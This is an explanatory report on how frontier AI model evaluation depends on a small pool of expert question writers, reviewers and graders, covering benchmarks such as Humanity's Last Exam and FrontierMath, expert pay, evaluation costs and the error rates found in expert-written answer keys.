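# Reliance on a small pool of elite experts to evaluate frontier AI models

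## What do experts do when a frontier model is evaluated?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers, governments and independent researchers evaluate them to learn what they can do, how often they fail and whether they could help someone cause serious harm. Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks. Each question or task is called an item, and its answer key is the reference answer used to judge whether a model's answer is right.

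As models have improved, evaluation tasks have become harder, and fewer people can say what the right answer is. Those who can are elite experts: specialists, usually with a doctorate or long professional experience, who can write, solve or check tasks at the limit of their field. An evaluation that depends on them is only as good as their judgement, so it matters how often they make mistakes and whether anyone else can notice.

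### The jobs

Experts write test items and their answer keys. Another specialist then reviews each item, judging whether it is clear, hard enough and correctly answered. Reviewing can be a tighter bottleneck than writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, has one called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of unsolved mathematical problems. Many mathematicians can contribute to it in parallel, but Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, reviews every problem himself and calls this a limiting factor.

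Experts also set human baselines, which are the scores people get on the same items as the model. Without a baseline, a model's score of 60 percent is hard to interpret. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, experts answered each other's questions, which showed that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. Many benchmarks have no comparable baseline. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They built their measures without human baselines, which they describe as often unavailable or inconsistently measured.

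In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for harmful abilities or failures, before or after release. They may work without a list of test questions. For example, a virologist might question the model for a day and judge whether its advice would work in a laboratory.

Other tasks, such as writing a financial analysis or advertising copy, have no single right answer. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading open-ended answers. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a worker at the data company Mercor on a project where several hundred people wrote sample requests, an ideal response to each, and a detailed list of what made the response ideal, with each task taking hours. That project produced training data, but the same people can also evaluate models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an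 Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach models and to grade them.

The remaining job is to read the model's output and grade it, using a rubric, an answer key or only the grader's own knowledge. When answers are short, a model judge (an AI model that grades another model's answers) can do this instead.

### Why crowd workers gave way to specialists

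Ordinary people could once write test items that good models failed. *Beat the AI* (2020) describes an early set-up in which an annotator wrote a question about a passage, a model tried to answer it, and the question entered the dataset only if the model got it wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) looked at two datasets of this type. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the items, and the models they tried to beat included BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, language models that are tiny by present standards.

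Everyday knowledge is not enough to test stronger models. Existing benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much chance alone would move it. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. For example, if the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 88 percent on a benchmark of 2,500 items, the index is 0.90, in the highest of their five bands. If the fifth-best model scores 80 percent instead, the index is 0.14.

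By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or more), but I would not rely on that count.

The formula uses the square root of the number of items, so 2,500 items count as 50, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full 2,500, the value for the example of 90 against 88 percent falls from 0.90 to below 0.01. When the team used full item counts, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3 percent of them remained in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the number found to be saturated. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, although the crowdsourced ones are older overall, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated.

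The quality of the answer key also matters more as a benchmark nears saturation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well systems pick the intended meaning of a word, finds leading systems within a point of each other, close enough that the few percent of wrong labels begin to determine their order.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the data company Scale AI began to assemble in 2024. While preparing it, they found that undergraduates' questions tended to be too easy for the models. In its call for contributions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, CAIS strongly encouraged writers to have doctoral-level training or at least five years in a technical industry job. As a rule of thumb, it considered a question probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate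 could understand it.

The mathematician cesaregardito, who had two questions accepted into *Humanity's last exam*, began with group theory at the level of a good undergraduate and went on to his master's notes, but the models solved nearly everything. They started to fail some of his questions when he turned to modular representation theory, the subject of his doctorate. He stresses that this material was not necessarily harder than his master's material, only less common. The models solved everything he wrote on Galois theory, which is widely taught. If his experience is typical, people looking for questions that models fail will tend to end up in subjects where few others could check the answers.

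### One question, from submission to mark

The HLE paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), prints several sample questions. One describes a small paired bone that hummingbirds have where a tail muscle attaches, and asks how many paired tendons the bone supports. This question went through the same procedure as all the others.

The contributor submitted the question, the answer, a written rationale, and their name and institution. Human judgement matters most at this step, because the number the contributor believed to be correct became the answer key.

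Before any reviewer saw the question, AI models tried to answer it. This step, called adversarial filtering, keeps only questions that current models get wrong. A text-only question like this one went to six models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview), and all six had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that model may have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that went on to human review.

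The filter depends on the contributor, because a model's answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the contributor's answer key. If the key is mistaken, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes. Suppose that 2 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 1,400, had a wrong key. Nearly all of them would pass, and they would make up almost 11 percent of the 13,000 that passed. The 2 percent is invented, but the fivefold increase follows from the low pass rate.

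*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives each item to several frontier models and treats their disagreement with the answer key as a reason to suspect the key. HLE's filter admitted questions because of that same disagreement. A contributor who read the models' attempts could still catch a mistake, and cesaregardito reports three cases in which a model found a better answer than his own.

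The choice of filter models affects the results too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* found that the strongest filter models distorted the ranking of the tested models most. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, therefore filters with five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and keeps them separate from the proprietary models it ranks. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tested its candidate questions on four models in turn and kept the 3,466 that none solved, but it used source documents and human checks to establish separately that the questions were valid.

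HLE, by contrast, ranked some of the same models that had been used to filter its questions. Their low first scores, from 2.7 percent for GPT-4o to 8.0 percent for o1, were partly a result of this design, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges. But the design was not the only cause, since DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored only 8.5 percent on the text-only questions.

The hummingbird question next reached human reviewers. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they came from Scale AI's Outlier platform and held graduate degrees in their fields. They chose submissions in their own domain, scored them against a standard rubric and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews. Reviewers mostly judged whether a question was precise, closed-ended and difficult. The instructions in the earlier preprint, Phan, Gatti and colleagues' *Humanity's Last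 Exam* (2025), allow three to five minutes per review and do not require reviewers to check a solution if doing so would take more than five. Confirming the number of tendons on a hummingbird's tail bone would presumably take longer, so reviewers probably did not have to check that answer.

Reviewers could also reject a question that every model had failed, so the benchmark partly reflects judgments about what belongs in an expert exam. Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an account by one contributor, describes a question about hyperfactorials, which are products of numbers raised to their own powers. All the models failed it, but the human reviewers rejected it as too simple. The contributor submitted a later question with an argument for why it was not too simple, and the reviewers accepted it.

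About 6,000 candidate questions reached the second round, in which organisers and reviewers they had trained approved or rejected each one. This left 2,700 public questions and a private set. After release, the organisers invited error reports, checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate. They also removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and ended with 2,500. Faulty questions still remained, and models score 7 to 10 percentage points higher on *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version.

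When a new model takes the exam, it returns an explanation, a final answer and a statement of its confidence. A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the final answer with the answer key. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, but only to decide whether the two answers match, allowing for equivalent formats and a small margin on numerical problems. Scale Labs notes that another judge model or prompt could mark edge cases slightly differently, for example by requiring more or less precision. The hummingbird question leaves little room for such differences, because the mark depends on whether the model's number equals the contributor's. The question is worth 0.04 percentage points of the total.

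The overall score also depends on which questions the organisers collected and approved. Mathematics makes up 41 percent of HLE and engineering 4 percent, so a given improvement in mathematics raises the overall score about ten times as much as the same improvement in engineering.

### When two graders agree

HLE can use a model judge because its answers are short. For a diagnosis or a research plan, evaluators often need human graders, and a common check on them is to have two experts grade the same work. Inter-rater agreement is how often two or more graders give the same verdict on it. The raw percentage can mislead when most of the answers are good. Suppose two graders each read the same 100 answers, each passes 90 of them, and the two agree on 84. Their verdicts must then fall as follows:

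| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A passes** | 82 | 8 |
| **Grader A fails** | 8 | 2 |

Agreement of 84 percent sounds respectable. But two people who each passed 90 answers at random, without reading any, would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them on average and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would agree on 0.82 by chance. Kappa is agreement corrected for what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

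κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

In the table, at least one of the two graders failed each of 18 answers, but both failed only 2 of them, so the graders barely agree on which answers are the strong model's mistakes. If each had passed 50 answers and failed 50, the same 84 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on the graders, and readers need the pass rates to interpret it. Lopsided mixes like this one become more common as models improve and fewer of their answers fail.

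Even a high kappa cannot show that the graders are right, because it measures only whether they agree. If the contributor of the hummingbird question miscounted the tendons, kappa could not reveal the mistake, since only one person gave an answer and there is no agreement to measure. Someone has to solve the question again to find the error.

Disagreement among experts is easier to detect because their recorded verdicts differ. If it comes from a misunderstanding, clearer wording or a better rubric can resolve it, but if the field itself is divided, an answer key with only one answer hides the division.

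Kappa does not reveal errors that experts share, and it can be a perfect 1 when they are all wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, includes only items that both independent expert validators answered correctly, meaning that both gave the writer's answer. This rule removes many individual mistakes, because an item with a wrong answer stays in only if both validators make the same mistake as the writer. But if all three learned the same false belief from a textbook, the item would pass, and a third validator who learned from that textbook would approve it too.

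## How few people can do this work, and what do they cost?

Many people can check an answer key in undergraduate chemistry by solving the questions themselves. At the frontier of a research field, only a few people in the world may be able to do this, and most of them are busy with their own research.

### From a profession to a handful of people

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, gives an idea of how few people can do this work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account by one of the problem writers, prints a sample question that starts by defining a prime number through four conditions. One condition concerns the class number of a quadratic field, and another concerns the rational points on an elliptic curve. According to the account, even mathematicians cannot parse the question unless they are experts in analytic and algebraic number theory.

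Writing such a question takes more than understanding it. In *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, an advertisement for up to three authors, Epoch AI asked for doctoral-level mathematics, experience with hard problems that need programming, and a basic command of Python. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a bonus. Authors also had to review each other's questions and keep them off Slack, Discord, Google Drive and similar services, because a leaked question might enter a model's training data.

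Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add that an expert needs to know how current models fail and how to design a test that exposes those failures. A distinguished surgeon who has hardly used a model may write questions that are too easy for it. Esposito and Zhang use the label "evaluative 1%" for the people who meet all these requirements, but the figure does not come from a count.

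Other requirements are unrelated to ability. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may need people with a security clearance. Experts also need free time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and that the hardest take days. An independent evaluator also should not work for the company whose model is being tested. That condition excludes more people than it used to, because many prominent mathematicians left for private AI companies in 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*.

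Suppose a subfield has 2,000 active researchers. A third of them could write or check a frontier item, a third of those know current models well, a third of those have time, and a third of those have no conflict of interest. That leaves about 25 people, or about 8 if the work also needs a clearance that only a third of them hold. These fractions are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the requirements are independent, which they probably are not. The researchers who know the models best often work for AI companies or advise them, so an organiser who wants people with that knowledge and no conflict of interest may find even fewer.

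### Counts from real projects

Humanity's Last Exam recruited far more widely than the other academic benchmarks discussed here. Epoch AI counts nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. They covered over 100 subjects, or about ten contributors per subject on average. Many subjects must have had fewer, because so many of the questions are in mathematics.

FrontierMath has a much smaller pool of authors. Early descriptions put the number at about 60, and *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, puts it at more than 70. They wrote around 300 problems for Epoch's first three difficulty tiers, or about four each.

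For Tier 4, which was meant to challenge even academic mathematicians, Epoch AI asked several dozen people to spend a weekend together. Each was to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research, and Epoch planned for them to work with the colleagues closest to them in research area. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* describes the event, held in Berkeley in May 2025. Thirty mathematicians, in groups of six, spent two days trying to devise problems that they could solve and that o4-mini, then a recent OpenAI model, could not. They found ten. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia who helped lead the meeting, offered what he considered a good doctoral-level problem and watched the model solve it in about ten minutes.

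These headcounts include only the people the organisers recruited, and many more may have been able to do the work. HLE's contributors were volunteers who heard about a prize. For a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI is looking for contributors through 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, so it evidently expects to find suitable people outside its own network.

Projects that ran out of people are better evidence of a shortage. Yale physicists audited only 56 of the 70 challenges in the physics benchmark CritPt because they lacked people and expertise. Grading can also take many people. First Proof, a test of research-level proofs, used 30 referees.

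Experts are more plentiful in medicine, law and finance. Mercor, the largest firm discussed here that supplies expert labour to AI companies, advertises a network of more than 5 million experts, including physicians, lawyers, engineers and consultants. Most of them have presumably registered without doing much work. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts the number Mercor pays at around 30,000, which is still thirty times the number of HLE contributors. Mercor and the legal AI company Harvey have built a benchmark of 1,749 attorney-written legal tasks in 24 practice areas. The best model on it, Gemini 4 Argon, scores 27.4 percent, so a benchmark can be difficult for the best models even in a field with many qualified writers.

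A large supply of potential recruits does not guarantee good benchmark coverage, though. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the 923 occupations in a US government classification. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more benchmark prompts. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations and 5 of 7 legal ones, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map misses question-and-answer tests of medical knowledge because it includes only public, unsaturated benchmarks that test models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Even so, the gap probably exists because nobody has paid for those benchmarks or chosen to build them, since a lack of nurses and physicians can hardly explain it.

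### What experts earn

Academic benchmarks usually pay by the question. HLE's $500,000 prize pool came to only $200 for each of the 2,500 final questions and about $7 for each of the 70,000 logged attempts, though *EternalMath* (2026), a project that generates mathematics problems automatically, cites the pool as a sign of how expensive expert labour is. Contributors competed for the money, so many of them must have earned little or nothing. They were also credited as authors, and their names fill several pages of Phan and colleagues' paper. HLE was cheap mainly because academics gave away most of their time.

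Epoch AI advertised $300 for the easiest acceptable questions and up to $1,000 for the hardest, plus $2,000 a month for full-time authors. It expected an author to earn about $10,000 a month in total, which would take eight of the hardest questions or 27 of the easiest. At 160 hours a month, that is about $63 an hour for someone with doctoral-level mathematics.

The Tier 4 fee was higher, at $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve, according to Live Science. The thirty mathematicians at Berkeley would have earned $75,000 between them for their ten problems, or $156 per person-hour if they worked eight-hour days. This leaves out preparation time, so the true hourly figure was lower.

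At these rates, the fees for the current FrontierMath problems would total roughly $411,000 to $618,000. Epoch AI lists 338 problems, of which 295 are in Tiers 1 to 3, leaving 43 in Tier 4. The total assumes $300 to $1,000 for each of the 295 and $7,500 for each of the 43. Staff, travel, reviewing and corrections would cost extra.

Expert-labour firms normally pay by the hour. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, gives advertised rates of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects advertisements from the firms' job boards and gives the median hourly rate for each type of work on 4 December 2026. Two Mercor listings, *Geophysics Expert* and *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, help to show how much more a single firm pays for a specialism.

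| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI (median) | $300 | AITraining.jobs |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Mathematics and science at micro1 (median) | $90 | AITraining.jobs |
| Geophysicist designing and reviewing benchmarks at Mercor | $80–$90 | Mercor |
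| Generalist with a bachelor's degree and 2–3 years' experience, or a master's student, at Mercor | $50–$60 | Mercor |
| Red-teaming and AI safety at Mercor (median) | $50 | AITraining.jobs |

Rates don't depend only on scarcity. There are far fewer condensed matter physicists than lawyers, but the lawyer's rate is more than twice as high, probably because lawyers can earn more elsewhere. Law360's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes* reports that the highest rates law firms charge for an associate are approaching $2,500 an hour. The associate receives only part of that, but $400 an hour seems less extravagant by comparison. A geophysicist with experience in mineral exploration earns about 50% more than a Mercor generalist, and no more than the average Mercor contractor.

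Pay depends at least as much on the firm as on the field. Among jobs open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs finds a median advertised rate of $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In mathematics and science, the medians range from $37 at Invisible to $114 at AfterQuery. Some of these differences must come from grouping different jobs under one heading, since one firm may be looking for a senior cardiologist and another for someone to label invoices. Advertised rates may also differ from what people earn.

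Mercor's average hourly pay has hardly changed while its business has grown. In January 2026, Fortune (2026), citing the company's website, reported that contractors earned an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total. By November, Mercor reported $90 an hour and more than $4 million a day. If all of the money was hourly pay, contractors went from roughly 23,000 hours of work a day to 44,000, equivalent to going from about 2,900 people working eight-hour days to 5,600. Hours nearly doubled while the average rate rose by less than 5 percent, which does not suggest a general shortage of qualified people. Small fields could still have shortages that the average doesn't show, because a few very expensive specialists barely change an average over tens of thousands of contractors.

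AI companies probably pay much more than the experts receive. Mercor says it pays experts more than $4 million a day, which comes to about $1.5 billion a year. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment research firm, estimates that the company's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. If both figures are about right, clients pay roughly $2 for every dollar that reaches an expert.

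### Expert time against computer time

Running evaluations has also become more expensive as benchmarks have moved from single questions to long tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices from published evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models as agents, spent about $40,000 to run 9 models on 9 benchmarks once. The average was nearly $500 per model and benchmark, but a single run of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, can cost $2,829. Doing every run eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

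These sums are similar in size to what organisers spend on questions. The whole HLE prize pool would pay for about twelve runs of the leaderboard, or for one run with eight repetitions and part of another. But a benchmark's owner pays for a question once and can use it on every later model until it saturates or leaks, whereas computing must be paid for again with each new model, so an expensive question can be cheap per use. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem, each with up to a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). At $75 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.1, the output would cost at most $300 per problem for each model. At that maximum, a $7,500 question costs as much as running it on 25 models, excluding input tokens.

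Human baselines make experts a much larger share of an evaluation's cost. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven research engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one pass by a model costs between $140 and $840 in computing, while the human baseline took 71 expert attempts. If every attempt lasted the full eight hours and the experts earned $90 an hour, their pay would total about $51,000, at least 60 times the computing cost of one model's pass. Some baselines are cheaper because people take part for reasons other than pay. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* guaranteed participants $150 for four and a half hours, or $33 an hour, with a further $10,000 in prizes.

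Grading is the largest recurring use of expert time, unless the answers are easy to check. PaperBench tests whether a model can reproduce 20 machine learning papers and grades the results against 8,316 criteria. Grading the full set with o3-mini costs $1,320. A person who needed only one minute per criterion would take 139 hours and, at $90 an hour, cost about $12,500. One minute is probably too little to read the relevant code, so the real difference would be larger. FrontierMath avoids this cost by requiring an exact number as the answer. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes answers of at least about 20 digits and says this constraint made a benchmark of that size possible. However, it also excludes problems whose solution is a proof or an explanation.

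Computing costs may grow faster than expert costs. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said at a machine learning conference in July 2026 that models would soon be able to work for weeks, and that evaluating one could eventually take longer than training it, according to The Information. Cheaper tokens could offset some of the added computing cost. Expert time has no comparable source of savings, except where a model can take over part of the work.

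### The Benchmark Ceiling model

Esposito and Zhang try to explain why the need for experts should grow as models improve. In their model, every item has a difficulty θ, and the best AI systems have a capability c on the same scale. A further quantity, z, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far developers or their systems can already predict the item, for instance because it appeared in training data. An item's power to distinguish between frontier systems is then

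d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where φ is a function with a single peak at zero. An item informs most when its difficulty matches the systems' capability. If it is much easier, all the best systems solve it, and if it is much harder, they all fail.

The paper doesn't specify the exact shape of φ. If φ(x) = exp(−x²), the same curve as in the saturation index, a well-matched item that nobody has seen has d = 1. Its d falls to 0.37 if capability rises by one unit and to 0.02 if it rises by two. A well-matched item that is half predictable (z = 0.5) has d = 0.5.

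The benchmark's validity, B, is the sum of d over all the items, weighted by their importance. The random error in a score has a variance of σ²/B², where σ² is a constant. If d falls from 1 to 0.37 for every item, B falls by the same proportion and the variance becomes about 7.4 times as large. Random error can then hide once-clear differences between systems, and the benchmark needs new items near θ = c.

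A benchmark may need relatively few new items if they are well matched to current systems, which would help when experts are scarce. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a filter that keeps only agent tasks with past success rates between 30 and 70 percent. The filter makes an evaluation 2 to 3.5 times smaller while largely preserving the ranking of systems. For MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, 100 well-chosen questions can stand in for 14,000 with an error of about 2 percent.

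The argument about cost is weaker because it rests on costs that Esposito and Zhang do not measure. They write C(θ) for the lowest cost of producing an item of difficulty θ, and assume that C rises with θ and that each further step in difficulty costs more than the one before. They call this their key scarcity assumption. Since useful items need θ close to c, replacing a benchmark would then cost more and more as AI systems improve.

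Pay data from micro1 cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour on the platform than they reported earning in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for the quarter with the most difficult tasks and the scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the estimated premium was about 28 percentage points higher in the most difficult quarter of tasks than in the easiest.

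These figures show that harder tasks pay better, but not that costs accelerate with difficulty. Testing for that would take at least three points on a scale of difficulty, and the paper gives only the difference between the top and bottom quarters. A premium of 35 to 50 percent is also modest for people who are supposed to be almost irreplaceable. Someone who earns $100 an hour in their main job would get $135 to $150. The paper's measure of difficulty includes how long a task takes, which makes it hard to tell whether the premium pays for scarce judgement or longer work, although the paper reports that the premium remains after adjusting for completion time. The data also do not include research mathematicians or scientists, who write much of HLE and all of FrontierMath.

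A price list from Korea fits the assumption better. Nova-Math's *A New Frontier-Level Math Benchmark*, a government-supported project, offered writers $36 for an easy question, $72 for a medium one, $326 for a hard one and $3,623 for a "challenge" question that current AI could not solve. The multiple from one level to the next grows from 2 to 4.5 to 11. FrontierMath's fees also jump, from at most $1,000 in Epoch's advertisement to $7,500 for Tier 4. But organisers chose these prices, and neither source shows how many people would have written the same questions for less. The levels also have no common unit, so if the step from "hard" to "challenge" is much bigger than the step from "easy" to "medium", cost might not rise faster than difficulty.

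Part of the jump in fees also reflects the time each problem takes. If a Tier 4 problem takes a week and an easier one takes half a day, the fee can rise tenfold without any change in the hourly rate. Money can buy more hours from qualified people more easily than it can increase the number of qualified people.

Another assumption of the model is that better evaluators produce harder items. But an item can also be difficult for AI models because its subject is uncommon, as cesaregardito's HLE questions suggest. An organiser could therefore collect many difficult items from ordinary specialists in obscure fields, without hiring the best people in any field. The formula for d also has no term for a wrong answer key, which can make an easy item look hard.

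Esposito has a financial connection to the conclusion of his paper with Zhang. The company micro1, which sells expert labour and supplied the data, names him as its chief economist on its web page for the paper. The paper recommends public money for recruiting elite evaluators and suggests that current rates may underpay them, both of which would help a firm like micro1. This does not make the model wrong, and the relation between difficulty and information does not depend on the pay data. But the claim that costs accelerate depends on an assumption for which the paper's best evidence comes from micro1. The paper lists the relation between evaluators' credentials and item difficulty as an open question.

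### People, money or willingness?

In law, medicine and software, money and priorities seem to be bigger constraints than a shortage of experts. Mercor roughly doubled its daily payments in 2026 without a large rise in its average rate. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online studies that once relied mainly on the general public. Someone who wants a benchmark for a healthcare occupation that existing ones don't cover could probably hire people to write it.

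Public benchmarking is especially short of money. Mercor pays its contractors $4 million a day, so in three hours it pays them as much as HLE offered in prizes altogether. Most of that work seems to produce training data and private evaluations, which benefit the company that buys them. A public benchmark benefits everyone who uses its results, including people who did not pay for it. Esposito and Zhang use α for the share of a benchmark's value that its producer can capture. Suppose that a new item costs $7,500 and is worth $50,000 to all its users together, but the producer captures only a tenth of that value, or $5,000. The producer will not buy the item, even though it is worth far more than it costs. Economists have long made this argument about public goods in general, and it does not depend on accelerating costs.

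Epoch AI says that paying mathematicians is the main cost of its benchmark of unsolved problems. To fund more problems, it sells access to the programs that check solutions. Independent groups also struggle to pay for computing, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. If laws require developers to find outside evaluators, demand for the same experts will rise, but there may also be more money to pay them.

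Willingness is harder to measure. Some experts object to helping AI companies, and others may dislike work they cannot discuss. Tier 4 writers signed a non-disclosure agreement and could communicate about the problems only through the messaging app Signal. Advisor Perspectives also describes "hefty" non-disclosure agreements at Mercor. Secrecy keeps the questions from leaking, but it also denies academics much of the credit they normally receive. HLE's offer of authorship suggests that this credit can be worth more to them than a small fee.

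FrontierMath is the clearest example of reluctance. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors did not know the details. In the comments on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, one of the mathematicians recalls guessing early on that an AI company was behind the project and drafting an email to withdraw, but not sending it. The mathematician later thought that staying had been right. The post suggests that others might have refused if they had known about the funding and OpenAI's access to the problems, but nobody seems to have counted how many. Refusals probably matter most in small subfields, where two or three could remove everyone able to check a question.

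In those subfields there really are too few people, at least for several years at a time. A number theorist may put aside a paper for a week in return for a higher fee, and one who distrusts AI companies may agree to help if the funder is public or authorship is promised. But these incentives can't quickly produce a second specialist, because the training takes years. The shortage affects checking questions more than writing them, since an organiser who lacks a writer in one subfield can collect questions from another, but an existing question needs a checker from its own subfield.

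## How often are expert-written answer keys wrong?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, several teams rechecked published benchmarks that experts had written and reviewed. They found defects in about an eighth to three fifths of the questions, depending on the benchmark and on what they counted as a defect.

Some of the mistakes are obvious on inspection. One physics question in HLE describes how four distant stars appear to two observers who move relative to each other. It asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄, where θ₁₄ is the apparent angle between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4. The answer key gave −√2, which is impossible because a cosine never exceeds 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the contributor had the right formula but made an arithmetic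 mistake in the last step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2 (about 0.59), and got no credit.

In other cases the key is right under one reading of the question and wrong under another. One question in the physics benchmark CritPt requires the lowest energy of a lattice of interacting spins, to three decimal places, but doesn't specify which of two common conventions describes the spins. The resulting energies differ by a factor of four, so a model that uses a different convention from the key can do the physics correctly and still be marked wrong.

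### Errors that the first reviewers missed

Early estimates of an error rate can be far too low. When the FrontierMath benchmark was new, mathematicians' reviews suggested that about 1 in 20 of its problems needed correcting, according to Digital Applied (2026), a website that covers AI releases. Epoch AI said the error rate was similar to that of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

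In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. So 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent, had errors, which is eight times the early estimate.

If 42 percent of the problems are defective, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one defect only about three times in 10,000, so chance does not explain the difference. The early reviewers must have missed most of the errors, unless they counted only more serious ones. The errors would be easy to miss. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes them as small but critical, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may accept a small false step that they would not have taken themselves. Solving each problem from scratch is a better check, but at five hours a problem, all 350 would take 1,750 hours, and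 each would need a specialist in its branch of mathematics.

A notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (roughly 117 of 350). Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review. After another month of review, the final count was 147, about 30 more than the AI-assisted review had flagged.

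The changelog allows a comparison between the three easier tiers and Tier 4, the research-level set:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (43%) | 19 (38%) |
| Removed, as a share of all problems | 1.7% | 14% |

The hardest problems did not have more errors overall. With only 50 problems in Tier 4, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance. But Tier 4 lost seven problems to removal, and it would have lost only one or two if removals had been spread evenly across the tiers. Repairing a problem takes someone who can solve it. For a research-level problem, that may mean its author and very few others, so Epoch AI may have had nobody who could repair these seven.

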